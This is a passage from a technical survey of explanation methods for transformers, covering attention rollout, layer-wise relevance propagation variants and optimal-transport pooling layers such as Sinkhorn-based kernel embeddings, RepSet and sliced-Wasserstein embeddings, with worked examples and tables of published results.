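Information from A can reach the final vector through the first layer's output at either position, so A's share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.54 and B's is 0.46. The second layer's own weights are 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, but rollout gives A the larger share because the vector at B already contained much of A's information.

On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with word replacement from 0.29 to 0.71. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the output. It reached 0.70, but the first layer's weights had already reached 0.69. Both methods did poorly on film reviews in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where their correlations with gradients were 0.13 and 0.14, against 0.09 for the raw weights.

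*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises this evaluation because the comparison scores came from the same network as the attention weights. That objection is fair if the aim is to find the words people consider relevant. But comparing the weights with how the network's output changes when a word is removed is a sensible way to test faithfulness.

### Why rollout fails

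The equal split between attention and the residual connection is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. A's share in the example would be 0.86 if the residual connection had a weight of 0, and 0.13 if it had a weight of 0.9. The true proportion depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors, which rollout ignores. Rollout includes residual connections but gives them the same weight everywhere, although *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) attributes noisy maps in image transformers partly to rollout neglecting them.

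Rollout scores are also never negative and do not depend on the predicted class. Rollout therefore gives the same heat map for "Why favourable?" and "Why unfavourable?", and it cannot show that the word "dull" counted against a film.

Rollout has a further problem in models that generate text, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Any share that reaches the first position stays there, because it has no earlier position to attend to. If the second of two tokens gives the first a weight of 0.4 in every layer, rollout averages the remaining 0.6 with 1 to account for the residual connection, so the second token keeps 0.8 of its own share per layer. After 32 layers it has 0.8³², or less than a thousandth, and rollout assigns the rest to the first token. Attention sinks at the first token make this bias worse. Abnar and Zuidema warn of the bias and recommend correcting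 for it.

Achtibat and colleagues tested explanation methods by removing words in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the area between the resulting curves of model confidence. A larger area means a better ranking. On film reviews in the language model LLaMA 2-7b, rollout scored −0.64 and a random ranking scored −0.01. On next-word prediction, the scores were −3.49 and −0.07. In an image transformer, where patches can attend in both directions, rollout scored 1.31 and a random ranking scored 0.01. The bias towards early tokens may explain part of this difference, though Achtibat and colleagues did not test that.

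### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the score. It divides the score among the numbers that entered the last layer, then divides each number's share, called its relevance, among the numbers that produced it, and so on back to the words. Where a number is a sum of terms, each term receives relevance in proportion to its size. The relevances in each layer should add up to the original score, a property called conservation.

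Attention complicates this scheme because it multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat the weights as constants while computing the explanation. Each coordinate of a value vector then receives

R(vᵢ) = aᵢvᵢ / (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ) × R(output)

In the film review, this method, now known as CP-LRP, gives the same exact split of the score as in the previous section. It is easy to program because it only involves multiplying each input by its gradient and blocking the gradient wherever it would pass through the attention weights.

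Ali and colleagues apply the same trick to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. Doubling the input to such a layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so the products of gradient and input sum to nearly zero and the relevance disappears. Treating the divisor as a constant prevents this.

Fixing the normalisation seems to have mattered more than fixing the attention weights. In one test, Ali and colleagues started with an empty text, added words in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct class. On short film reviews (SST-2), ordinary gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing the normalisation raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, fixing only the attention weights lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. CP-LRP was clearly better than rollout, which scored 0.713 on SST-2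 and 0.738 on IMDB, but these results are weak support for fixing the attention weights.

Treating attention weights as fixed can also hide an input's entire influence. In the SNLI model that Vashishth and colleagues studied, the second sentence affects the answer only by changing the attention weights on the first. CP-LRP would give the second sentence no relevance at that layer, even though the model can only guess without it.

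AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, therefore propagates relevance through the weights as well. For every product aᵢvᵢ, it gives half of the relevance to the value vector and half to the weight. It then passes the weight's half back to the attention score sᵢ:

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × [R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × (R(a₁) + … + R(aₙ))]

Finally, it splits this amount equally between the query and the key. In the film review example, the expression in square brackets is half the sensitivity aᵢ(vᵢ − 0.8) from the opening section.

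| Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, through the value | AttnLRP, through the key | AttnLRP, total | Fall in score after deletion, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.07 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| C | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The AttnLRP totals sum to only 0.42. The query receives 0.02, and the other 0.36 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

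AttnLRP is closer to the deletion result for A because it accounts for how A's large weight reduces the attention on B. But its rule multiplies by the attention scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to all three scores would leave the weights and the prediction unchanged, but would change the scores' relevance from −0.16, 0.20 and 0 to −0.25, 0.38 and −0.09.

In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews in LLaMA 2-7b, compared with 1.72 for CP-LRP. On next-word prediction the scores were 10.93 and 7.85. Some of this advantage may have little to do with attention weights, since the differences were largest in models with more non-linear components, such as Mixtral, which uses softmax to choose between specialised feed-forward blocks. In an image transformer, the two methods scored 6.19 and 6.06 once both used the same rule for reducing noise in the linear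 layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early LRP code for transformers applied the special rules only in attention blocks, not in feed-forward ones, which makes older comparisons harder to interpret.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP against leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods with the effect of removing one word at a time. It first shows that the relevance AttnLRP assigns by splitting equally can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives a relevance of 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 instead. In both cases, setting any of the three numbers to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

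One experiment compared two attention networks without softmax that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same parameters and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's explanations of the two had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. In an ordinary transformer, softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so this particular discrepancy cannot arise in the same way.

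You and colleagues then studied BERT. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out, then its score in a removal test. That score is higher when deleting the least relevant words first does less damage than deleting the most relevant first.

| Method | SST, correlation | IMDB, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
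| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two were nearly tied on IMDB. You et al. also applied CP-LRP's rule in some layers and AttnLRP's in the others, and found that most of the improvement over AttnLRP came from treating the attention weights as fixed in the middle and later layers.

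They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses the effect of a tiny change to estimate the effect of a large one, removing a word. This is plausible, but CP-LRP skips both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison doesn't show which of them is responsible.

The last row of the table also gives a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the truth. On IMDB, ranking words by leave-one-out did far worse in the removal test than either form of LRP. When several words are each enough to support the prediction, leave-one-out gives all of them low scores, so a method can disagree with it and still identify the words that matter together. The removal test also has no consistent winner, since AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB.

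Researchers are still revising the rules. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions ignore the vectors that encode word order, which violates conservation. *HiLRP* (2026) splits many kinds of attention into four basic operations and gives each a rule that satisfies conservation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules in models that combine text with other data. Conservation alone is not enough to choose between such rules, and Sarpong and Commey want authors to report which one they used.

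### Learning to read attention patterns

Rollout and LRP follow fixed formulas, but *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words matter from BERT's attention weights. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the weight that the classification token gives to that token in each of the 12 heads, and the weight that the token gives to the classification token in each head. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1.

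Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks and tested it on the third. The tasks were judging sentiment (SST-2), recognising ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The correct answers for training were words that people, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had marked as justifying a label. The test used words that human annotators had marked. The table gives F1 scores.

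| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet did better than the average attention weights on all three tasks, so separate heads contain information that is lost in averaging. Its advantage over the other methods is less certain. Those methods had to select a fixed number of words per text, while the number ExpNet selected could vary, and on CoLA all 12 did worse than random selection. On a measure that needs no cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

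Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, which can be far from faithfulness, as one of Mihaila's results shows. On HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only the weights from each word to the classification token matched the words people had marked better than the full version did, scoring 0.503. In BERT's last layer, those weights affect only the final vectors of the words, which the classifier does not use, so changing them there would not change the prediction.

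### Moving attention to chosen words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights directly to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help language models retain context by relaying information. In every head and layer, they added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of each such token before softmax. At the strongest setting, the mean attention on these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent in relative terms, for instance from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

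The models' behaviour hardly improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, with a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya measure these effects as changes in "degradation", a term they define exactly only for attention weights, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

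They conclude that such tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that giving a whole class of words more attention does not reliably help. Because they changed every head at once, useful and harmful changes may have cancelled each other out. They also checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

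Dangal and Shakya also argue that the speed at which attention declines with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Each test presented four invented facts, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. With the target 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of tests and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention declines faster in LLaMA, so its lower score is what one would expect if the decline did matter, although Dangal and Shakya say the result contradicts that prediction. With so few models, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

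### Removing heads, and what attention maps are good for

Removing single heads is a more targeted intervention. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) first measured how strongly each head concentrates its attention by averaging its largest weight. In translation models, this measure agreed reasonably well with the head's importance as estimated by an early form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The clear exception was a first-layer head that tends to attend to the rarest words in a sentence. Its largest weights were low on average, but it was by far the most important head in its layer.

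Voita and colleagues then trained the model further with a penalty on the number of active heads. In an English–Russian model, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence while losing only 0.15 BLEU. Heads that attend to neighbouring words or follow grammatical relations were removed last. (Kadem and Zheng describe the heads for neighbouring words as among the least important in this study, contrary to what Voita and colleagues report.) During the extra training, some of the remaining heads took over functions from those removed, so the original model may still have used the 38 heads.

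Kadem and Zheng also review work by Michel and colleagues, who set the output of one head at a time to zero. Some heads with large weights could be removed with almost no effect, while others that looked minor were critical. Such tests can underestimate the importance of a head that has a duplicate, because removing either one has little effect even when removing both has a large one. Setting an output to zero can also produce vectors unlike those the network normally processes, so some researchers substitute the head's average output.

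Mondal and Jagtap note that many people still use attention maps for debugging, and Kadem and Zheng recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. Voita and colleagues took this approach, looking at the maps of the heads that LRP ranked highly, guessing what each head did, and counting how often the guess was right. One head's largest weight linked a verb to its direct object in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for a rule based only on word position. Pruning then showed that the translations depended on heads of this kind.

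The same approach can work for a single prediction. In one sentence that Abnar and Zuidema's verb model got wrong, rollout gave a high weight to a plural noun that was not the subject of the missing verb. Replacing that noun with a singular one changed the prediction.

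## How pooling with reference sets and transport plans works

Some pooling layers compare the inputs with a reference set of learned vectors, whereas attention scores them against a query. Many of these layers match inputs to reference vectors by solving an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Depending on the design, the layer may pass the rest of the network a weighted sum for each reference vector, a single score for the whole match, or a long list of differences between matched numbers.

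### Moving mass between two small sets

Suppose that n inputs x₁, …, xₙ hold masses a₁, …, aₙ, and that p reference vectors z₁, …, zₚ have to receive masses b₁, …, bₚ. Both lists of masses sum to 1. Moving one unit of mass from xᵢ to zⱼ costs Cᵢⱼ. A transport plan is a table P whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the mass that input i sends to reference vector j. No entry may be negative, and the table has to satisfy the marginal constraints:

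Pᵢ₁ + … + Pᵢₚ = aᵢ for every input i

P₁ⱼ + … + Pₙⱼ = bⱼ for every reference vector j

An optimal plan is a table that meets these constraints at the lowest total cost, which is the sum of all the products CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ.

In the film review, A, B and C have the vectors (0.5, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The reference vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 0), and the cost is the squared distance. Mass is split equally within each set, so each input sends out 1/3 and each reference vector receives 1/2.

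| Input | Cost to (2, 1) | Cost to (0, 0) | Mass sent to (2, 1) | Mass sent to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.25 | 0.25 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

We can find this plan by comparing the two costs for each input. Per unit of mass, going to (2, 1) instead of (0, 0) costs 3 more for A, 5 less for B and 9 more for C. To minimize the total cost, we therefore fill (2, 1) with all of B and then half of A. The rest goes to (0, 0), and the total cost is 0.92.

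A is much closer to (0, 0) than to (2, 1), and all of it would go to (0, 0) if the reference vectors could receive any amount. Half of A goes to (2, 1) only because that reference vector must receive a fixed total, so a large entry in a plan does not necessarily mean that two vectors are similar.

A pooling layer can use the plan as a set of weights. For each reference vector, it adds up the inputs multiplied by the mass they send there. Dividing by the mass received, 1/2, gives

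(1/3 × (2, 1) + 1/6 × (0.5, 0)) / (1/2) = (1.5, 0.67)

(1/3 × (−1, 0) + 1/6 × (0.5, 0)) / (1/2) = (−0.5, 0)

The average of these two vectors is (0.5, 0.33), which is also the result of mean pooling. The two match for any inputs and any reference vectors as long as the masses are equal, because every input sends out the same total mass. In that case, transport splits the average into parts, but unlike attention, it cannot give one input more weight overall than another. Any difference in influence has to come from later layers, which can treat the parts differently.

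The plan in the example has four non-zero entries out of six. Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that there is always an optimal plan with at most n + p − 1 non-zero entries. The idea is that if the non-zero entries form a closed loop through the table, one can add a little mass to every second entry of the loop and take it from the others without changing any row or column total. Either this change or its reverse does not raise the cost, so one can continue until an entry reaches zero and the loop breaks. For a protein of 1,000 amino acids and 100 reference vectors, at most 1,099 of the 100,000 entries need to be non-zero, so most amino acids go to a single reference vector.

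### Smoothing the plan with Sinkhorn's algorithm

Exact plans are slow to compute. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) noted that comparing two histograms with a few hundred bins each could take more than a few seconds. Exact plans are also hard to train through. As A moves, the plan in the table stays the same until A's extra cost falls below B's or rises above C's, and then it jumps. Small changes in the reference vectors don't change the matches either, so gradients carry no information about how to improve the matches.

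Cuturi's remedy is to reward plans that spread the mass out. The layer then minimises

Σ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ − ε H(P), where H(P) = −Σ Pᵢⱼ (log Pᵢⱼ − 1)

H is the entropy of the plan, which is higher the more evenly the mass is distributed, and ε sets how much that counts. The solution is unique and always has the form

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ

with one unknown factor uᵢ for each row and one unknown factor vⱼ for each column. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these factors in a few simple steps:

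1. Fill the table with the numbers exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε).
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it sum to aᵢ.
3. Multiply each column by whatever factor makes it sum to bⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the table stops changing.

As Peyré points out, each update restores one marginal constraint and generally disturbs the other. The table shows the calculation for the film review with ε = 2. Each cell lists the mass sent to (2, 1), then the mass sent to (0, 0).

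| Stage | A | B | C | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first row step | 0.06, 0.27 | 0.31, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.63 |
| After the first column step | 0.08, 0.22 | 0.41, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| In the limit | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The first row step is a softmax, in which each input divides its mass between the reference vectors according to how close each one is to it. This leaves (2, 1) with too little mass. The column step corrects this, but the inputs then send out 0.30, 0.43 and 0.27 instead of 0.33 each. After ten rounds, A sends 0.158 to (2, 1), close to the final value of 0.159.

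Mialon and colleagues also found that about ten rounds were enough in practice. Every step uses only multiplication, division and exponentials, so gradients can pass through the whole calculation and training can use them to adjust the reference vectors. If the layer stops early after a column step, the reference vectors receive exactly their quotas, but the inputs send out only approximately equal amounts.

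As ε approaches zero, the smoothed plan approaches an exact one, or the one with the most entropy if several tie for the lowest cost. As ε grows, every input comes closer to dividing its mass among the reference vectors in proportion to their quotas, whatever the costs. In the film review, every entry would in the limit be 1/6 and both pooled vectors would be the ordinary average, (0.5, 0.33), so the reference vectors would make no difference. With ε = 2, the pooled vectors are (1.44, 0.65) and (−0.44, 0.01), close to the exact ones. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) stresses that plans become less sparse as ε increases. How clear-cut the matches look therefore depends partly on ε, which the experimenter chose, often because it gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

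Cuturi smoothed transport plans partly to save time, but he also argued that exact plans are extreme solutions that would hardly ever occur in nature, and that a smooth plan with a low cost is more informative. On handwritten digits, a classifier based on smoothed transport made fewer errors than one based on exact transport. That is a good reason to smooth for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the smoothed matches are easier to interpret.

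### A weighted sum for each reference vector

The optimal transport kernel embedding of Mialon and colleagues uses the plan directly as pooling weights. Its output is

√p × (Σᵢ Pᵢ₁ φ(xᵢ), …, Σᵢ Pᵢₚ φ(xᵢ))

This is a list of p vectors, one for each reference vector, however many inputs there are. If φ leaves the inputs unchanged, the output for the film review is (1.06, 0.47) and (−0.35, 0). These are the normalised sums from above divided by √2, a constant factor that the next layer can easily undo.

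Usually φ is a non-linear function that comes from a kernel, a measure of how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In practice, the layer computes the similarity of each input to a fixed set of anchor points and combines these similarities into a new vector. It then matches the new vectors to the reference set, so a reference vector may not correspond to any point in the original space.

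The cost is also a similarity with a minus sign, not a squared distance. For the version that Mialon and colleagues use in their experiments, this makes little difference. The squared distance between x and z is

|x|² + |z|² − 2 x · z

and the marginal constraints fix how much mass each x and each z contributes to the first two terms. Every plan therefore has the same total for those terms, and the plan that minimises squared distance is also the one that maximises the dot products. With smoothing, the two costs still give the same plan if ε is twice as large for squared distance.

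One can find the reference vectors without labels by running k-means, a standard clustering method, on the vectors from all the training inputs and taking the centre of each cluster. If labels are available, training can then adjust these centres along with the rest of the network.

Using one reference set for all inputs also makes it cheap to compare them. Let P and P′ be the plans for two proteins. The dot product of their embeddings matches each amino acid i of the first protein with each amino acid i′ of the second using the weight

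p × (Pᵢ₁P′ᵢ′₁ + … + PᵢₚP′ᵢ′ₚ)

Two amino acids therefore count as matched to the extent that they send mass to the same reference vectors. Mialon and colleagues show that these matching weights form a valid transport plan between the two proteins, though not the optimal one. With exact plans, the transport distance calculated through the reference set differs from the direct distance by at most twice the distance from the reference set to the nearer protein. For 1,000 proteins, the layer solves 1,000 transport problems instead of one for each of the roughly 500,000 pairs.

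### Transport compared with attention

In self-attention, the inputs supply the queries, so a sequence of n elements needs an n-by-n table of weights. Transport to a reference set of p vectors needs an n-by-p table. In one experiment on DNA sequences of 1,000 positions, Mialon and colleagues used 64 reference vectors, which reduces the table from a million entries to 64,000. A column of the transport plan also stands for the same reference vector in every sequence, whereas a column in self-attention stands for a position in one particular sequence.

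A closer relative is the pooling layer of the *Set Transformer*, which has k learned queries called seeds. Each seed has its own attention weights over the inputs, so the layer produces k outputs, though most experiments with this model use a single seed. The layer adds the seed to the weighted sum and passes the result through a feed-forward layer. With several seeds, a further self-attention layer mixes the outputs. These steps make the outputs a less direct record of what the layer combined than the sums in the kernel embedding. In a task that required reporting the largest number in a set, the average error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 0.21 with the learned query and 0.14 with max pooling, which is the ideal rule for this task.

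The main difference is which totals are fixed. Suppose an attention layer has two queries, (2, 1) and (0, 0), and uses plain dot products as scores. A, B and C then score 1, 5 and −2 with the first query, and all score 0 with the second. The transport columns in the table use the exact plan, divided by the mass that each reference vector receives.

| Input | Attention, (2, 1) | Attention, (0, 0) | Attention, total | Transport, (2, 1) | Transport, (0, 0) | Transport, total |
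|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In both cases, the weights for each query or reference vector sum to 1. Attention has no other constraint, so both queries can give weight to B, which gets almost four times as much in total as A or C. With transport, B sends all its mass to (2, 1) and has none left for (0, 0). The weights for one reference vector therefore depend on all the other reference vectors. Replacing (2, 1) with a different vector could change the second transport column completely, while the second attention column would stay the same.

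To find out how much transport contributes, Mialon and colleagues kept their model but replaced the transport plan with dot products between the inputs and the reference vectors. They tested it on sorting proteins into 1,195 types of fold, with fewer than 20 labelled examples per type on average. They also tested it on SST-2, the short film reviews, using word vectors from BERT as inputs. In the columns marked "unsupervised", only a linear classifier on top of the pooled vectors learned from labels. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

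| Pooling method | Folds, unsupervised | Folds, supervised | SST-2, unsupervised | SST-2, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 81.8 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Reference set with dot products | 78.2 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Reference set with transport | 85.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| *Set Transformer* | – | 79.2 | – | 87.9 |

On protein folds, transport beat dot products by 7.6 points without supervision but by only 1.2 points with it. Supervised dot products beat mean pooling by 3.4 points, so most of the supervised gain over mean pooling seems to come from having several learned reference vectors rather than from the transport plan. One likely reason transport helps more when labels cannot shape the reference vectors is that its marginal constraints force the layer to use all of them, although Mialon and colleagues did not test this.

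The *Set Transformer*'s poor result on proteins is weaker evidence about attention than the comparison with dot products, which keeps the rest of the model the same. The default *Set Transformer* overfitted, so Mialon and colleagues used a shallower one, but its accuracy still varied by several points between runs.

On SST-2, transport pooling did best without supervision, but supervised mean pooling beat it by 2.7 points. Mialon and colleagues describe the strongest competitor as a fully trained transformer. This suggests that the supervised baselines adjusted BERT itself, while the transport layer worked with fixed word vectors, so mean pooling's lead may have little to do with averaging. Even so, the result shows that a sophisticated pooling layer cannot make up for weaker input vectors. A similar pattern appeared when they added the unsupervised transport layer to protein language models.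 It raised accuracy on folds from 84.0 to 85.9 per cent for a model with 43 million parameters, but only from 95.0 to 95.2 per cent for one with 670 million.

### Adding position to the plan

A transport plan ignores the order of the inputs. Mialon and colleagues therefore offer an optional term that favours matches between similar relative positions. It multiplies each entry Pᵢⱼ by

exp(−(i/n − j/p)² / σ²)

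where σ controls how quickly the factor falls with distance. The layer does this after Sinkhorn's algorithm has finished and does not rebalance the table, so the marginal constraints no longer hold.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and A, B and C are the first, second and third words of the review. A's mass falls from 0.167 to 0.149 for the first reference vector and from 0.167 to 0.028 for the second. In total, A now supplies 0.18, B 0.30 and C 0.33, and the reference vectors receive 0.45 and 0.36. The inputs no longer have equal total weights, and "superb" has lost almost half its weight only because it comes first and one of its matches comes last. An explanation of the layer's output has to use the altered table, because the original plan records an intermediate step.

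The term can make a large difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it raised accuracy from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent with nine reference vectors, and from 78.4 to 81.8 per cent with 144. Mean pooling of the same image vectors reached 64.9 per cent.

Some recent models also use Sinkhorn's algorithm, but without a learned reference set. *Token Reduction via Local and Global Contexts Optimization* (2026) uses a transport plan to merge a video's tokens into fewer anchor tokens. The method picks the anchors from the video's frames, so they differ from one video to the next.

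### RepSet passes on only a matching score

RepSet, the model of Skianis and colleagues, also matches inputs to learned vectors, but it discards the matches afterwards. It has several reference sets, which Skianis and colleagues call hidden sets. For each one, it looks for the matching with the highest total score:

maximise Σ zᵢⱼ f(xᵢ, uⱼ), where f(x, u) = max(0, x · u)

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the vectors in the hidden set, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if input i and hidden vector j form a pair and 0 otherwise. Each input and each hidden vector can belong to at most one pair. This constraint is looser than the marginal constraints above because an input can go unmatched.

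Suppose that a hidden set contains (2, 1) and (1, 0). The scores with (2, 1) are 1 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, because C's dot product is negative. The scores with (1, 0) are 0.5, 2 and 0. B scores highest with both hidden vectors but can be paired with only one. Pairing B with (2, 1) and A with (1, 0) gives a total of 5.5, while swapping A and B gives 3, so the layer uses the first pairing and leaves C unpaired.

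The rest of the network receives only the number 5.5 from this hidden set, without the vectors of A and B or a record of which pairs produced the score. A one-word review with the vector (2.75, 0) would also score 5.5, so later layers could not distinguish the two reviews by this score alone. With m hidden sets, the network classifies the input from m such scores. Training treats the chosen pairs as fixed and moves each hidden vector in its partner's direction or the opposite direction, depending on the error.

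The "at most one" rule leaves many inputs out of each match. Skianis and colleagues used 50 hidden sets of 20 vectors each on a collection of BBC sports articles, which had an average of 117 different words per article. In an article with 117 different words, at least 97 have no partner in any given hidden set, though they may have one in another.

Finding the best matching is slow for large sets, so Skianis and colleagues also propose an approximation, ApproxRepSet. When there are more inputs than hidden vectors, it drops the rule that an input may have only one partner. Each hidden vector is then matched with the input that gives it the highest score. In the example, both hidden vectors match with B, and the total rises to 7. The approximate score can never be lower than the exact one, because every matching the original rules allow is still available. ApproxRepSet is in effect a form of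 max pooling that takes one maximum for each hidden vector and adds them up.

RepSet had lower error rates than the competing methods on six of eight text collections. On newsgroup posts, its error was 23.0 per cent, compared with 28.7 for attention pooling and 38.4 for mean pooling. ApproxRepSet, which drops the one-to-one rule, reached 23.8 per cent on the same posts and did slightly better than RepSet on Reuters news articles, with 2.8 per cent against 3.2. The rule therefore contributes little on these two collections. It helped more on the sports articles, where the error was 2.0 per cent with the rule and 4.3 without it. On medical abstracts, attention pooling did better than either version.

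### Sorting along many lines

If the inputs and reference points lie on a line and the cost is the squared distance, or any other convex function of the difference, one can find an optimal transport plan without a search by sorting both sets and filling the reference points with mass from left to right. Peyré justifies this by considering matches that cross, where the smaller of two inputs goes to the larger of two reference points and the larger input goes to the smaller point. Swapping the partners never increases the cost, so one can remove all the crossings.

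Sliced-Wasserstein embeddings make use of this shortcut. Their name comes from the Wasserstein distance, which for squared-distance costs is the square root of the lowest total cost of transport. Naderializadeh, Kolouri and colleagues (2021), in *Set Representation Learning with Generalized Sliced-Wasserstein Embeddings*, describe the procedure as a pooling layer. In its simplest form, the layer has L directions θ₁, …, θ_L and proceeds as follows:

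1. Take the dot product of a direction with every input and every reference vector, which places them all on a line.
2. Sort the inputs and the reference vectors along that line.
3. Match the smallest input with the smallest reference value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.
4. For each reference vector, record the value of the matched input minus the reference value.
5. Repeat this for every direction and join the results into one list of L × p numbers.

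The directions can be random or learned, and a small neural network can replace the dot product. If the sets differ in size, step 3 needs an adjustment. *SLOSH* (2021), a method for finding similar sets quickly, takes the rank of each reference value, finds the corresponding place in the sorted inputs, and interpolates between the two neighbouring values. With a protein of 1,000 amino acids and 100 reference vectors, at most 200 amino acids supply values for any one line, and the others affect the result only through the ranking.

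With 128 directions, this layer has 128 matchings instead of a single transport plan. An input may be matched with the first reference vector on one line and the second on another. The layer also passes on positions along these lines instead of weighted sums of whole vectors.

In return, the distance between two embeddings is exactly the sliced-Wasserstein distance between the sets, an average over the chosen lines, up to a constant factor. This is because the two sets produce lists of differences x − r and x′ − r on each line, and subtracting one list from the other cancels the reference values r. The kernel embedding, by contrast, only approximates transport between two inputs.

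The same cancellation limits the role of the reference vectors. After training, their values on each line are constants. These constants determine the order in which the layer lists the sorted inputs and the amount it subtracts from each. A following linear layer could reproduce both effects by rearranging its weights and changing its bias, so two quite different reference sets can lead to identical predictions. In the kernel embedding, by contrast, the reference vectors determine which inputs the layer adds together.

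### Pushing the matchings towards the original plan

Neighbours on a line may be far apart in the original space. The table shows exact transport on two lines for the film review, with the transport cost of each matching calculated from the distances between the original vectors.

| Direction | A, B and C on the line | (2, 1) and (0, 0) on the line | Resulting matches | Cost in the original space |
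|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5, 2, −1 | 2, 0 | B to (2, 1), C to (0, 0), A split | 0.92 |
| (−2, 5) | −1, 1, 2 | 1, 0 | C to (2, 1), A to (0, 0), B split | 4.25 |

The first line reproduces the optimal plan. The second matches "dull" with (2, 1), the reference vector that is furthest from it, and the cost is more than four times as high. (Directions normally have length 1, but rescaling them does not change the order of the points.)

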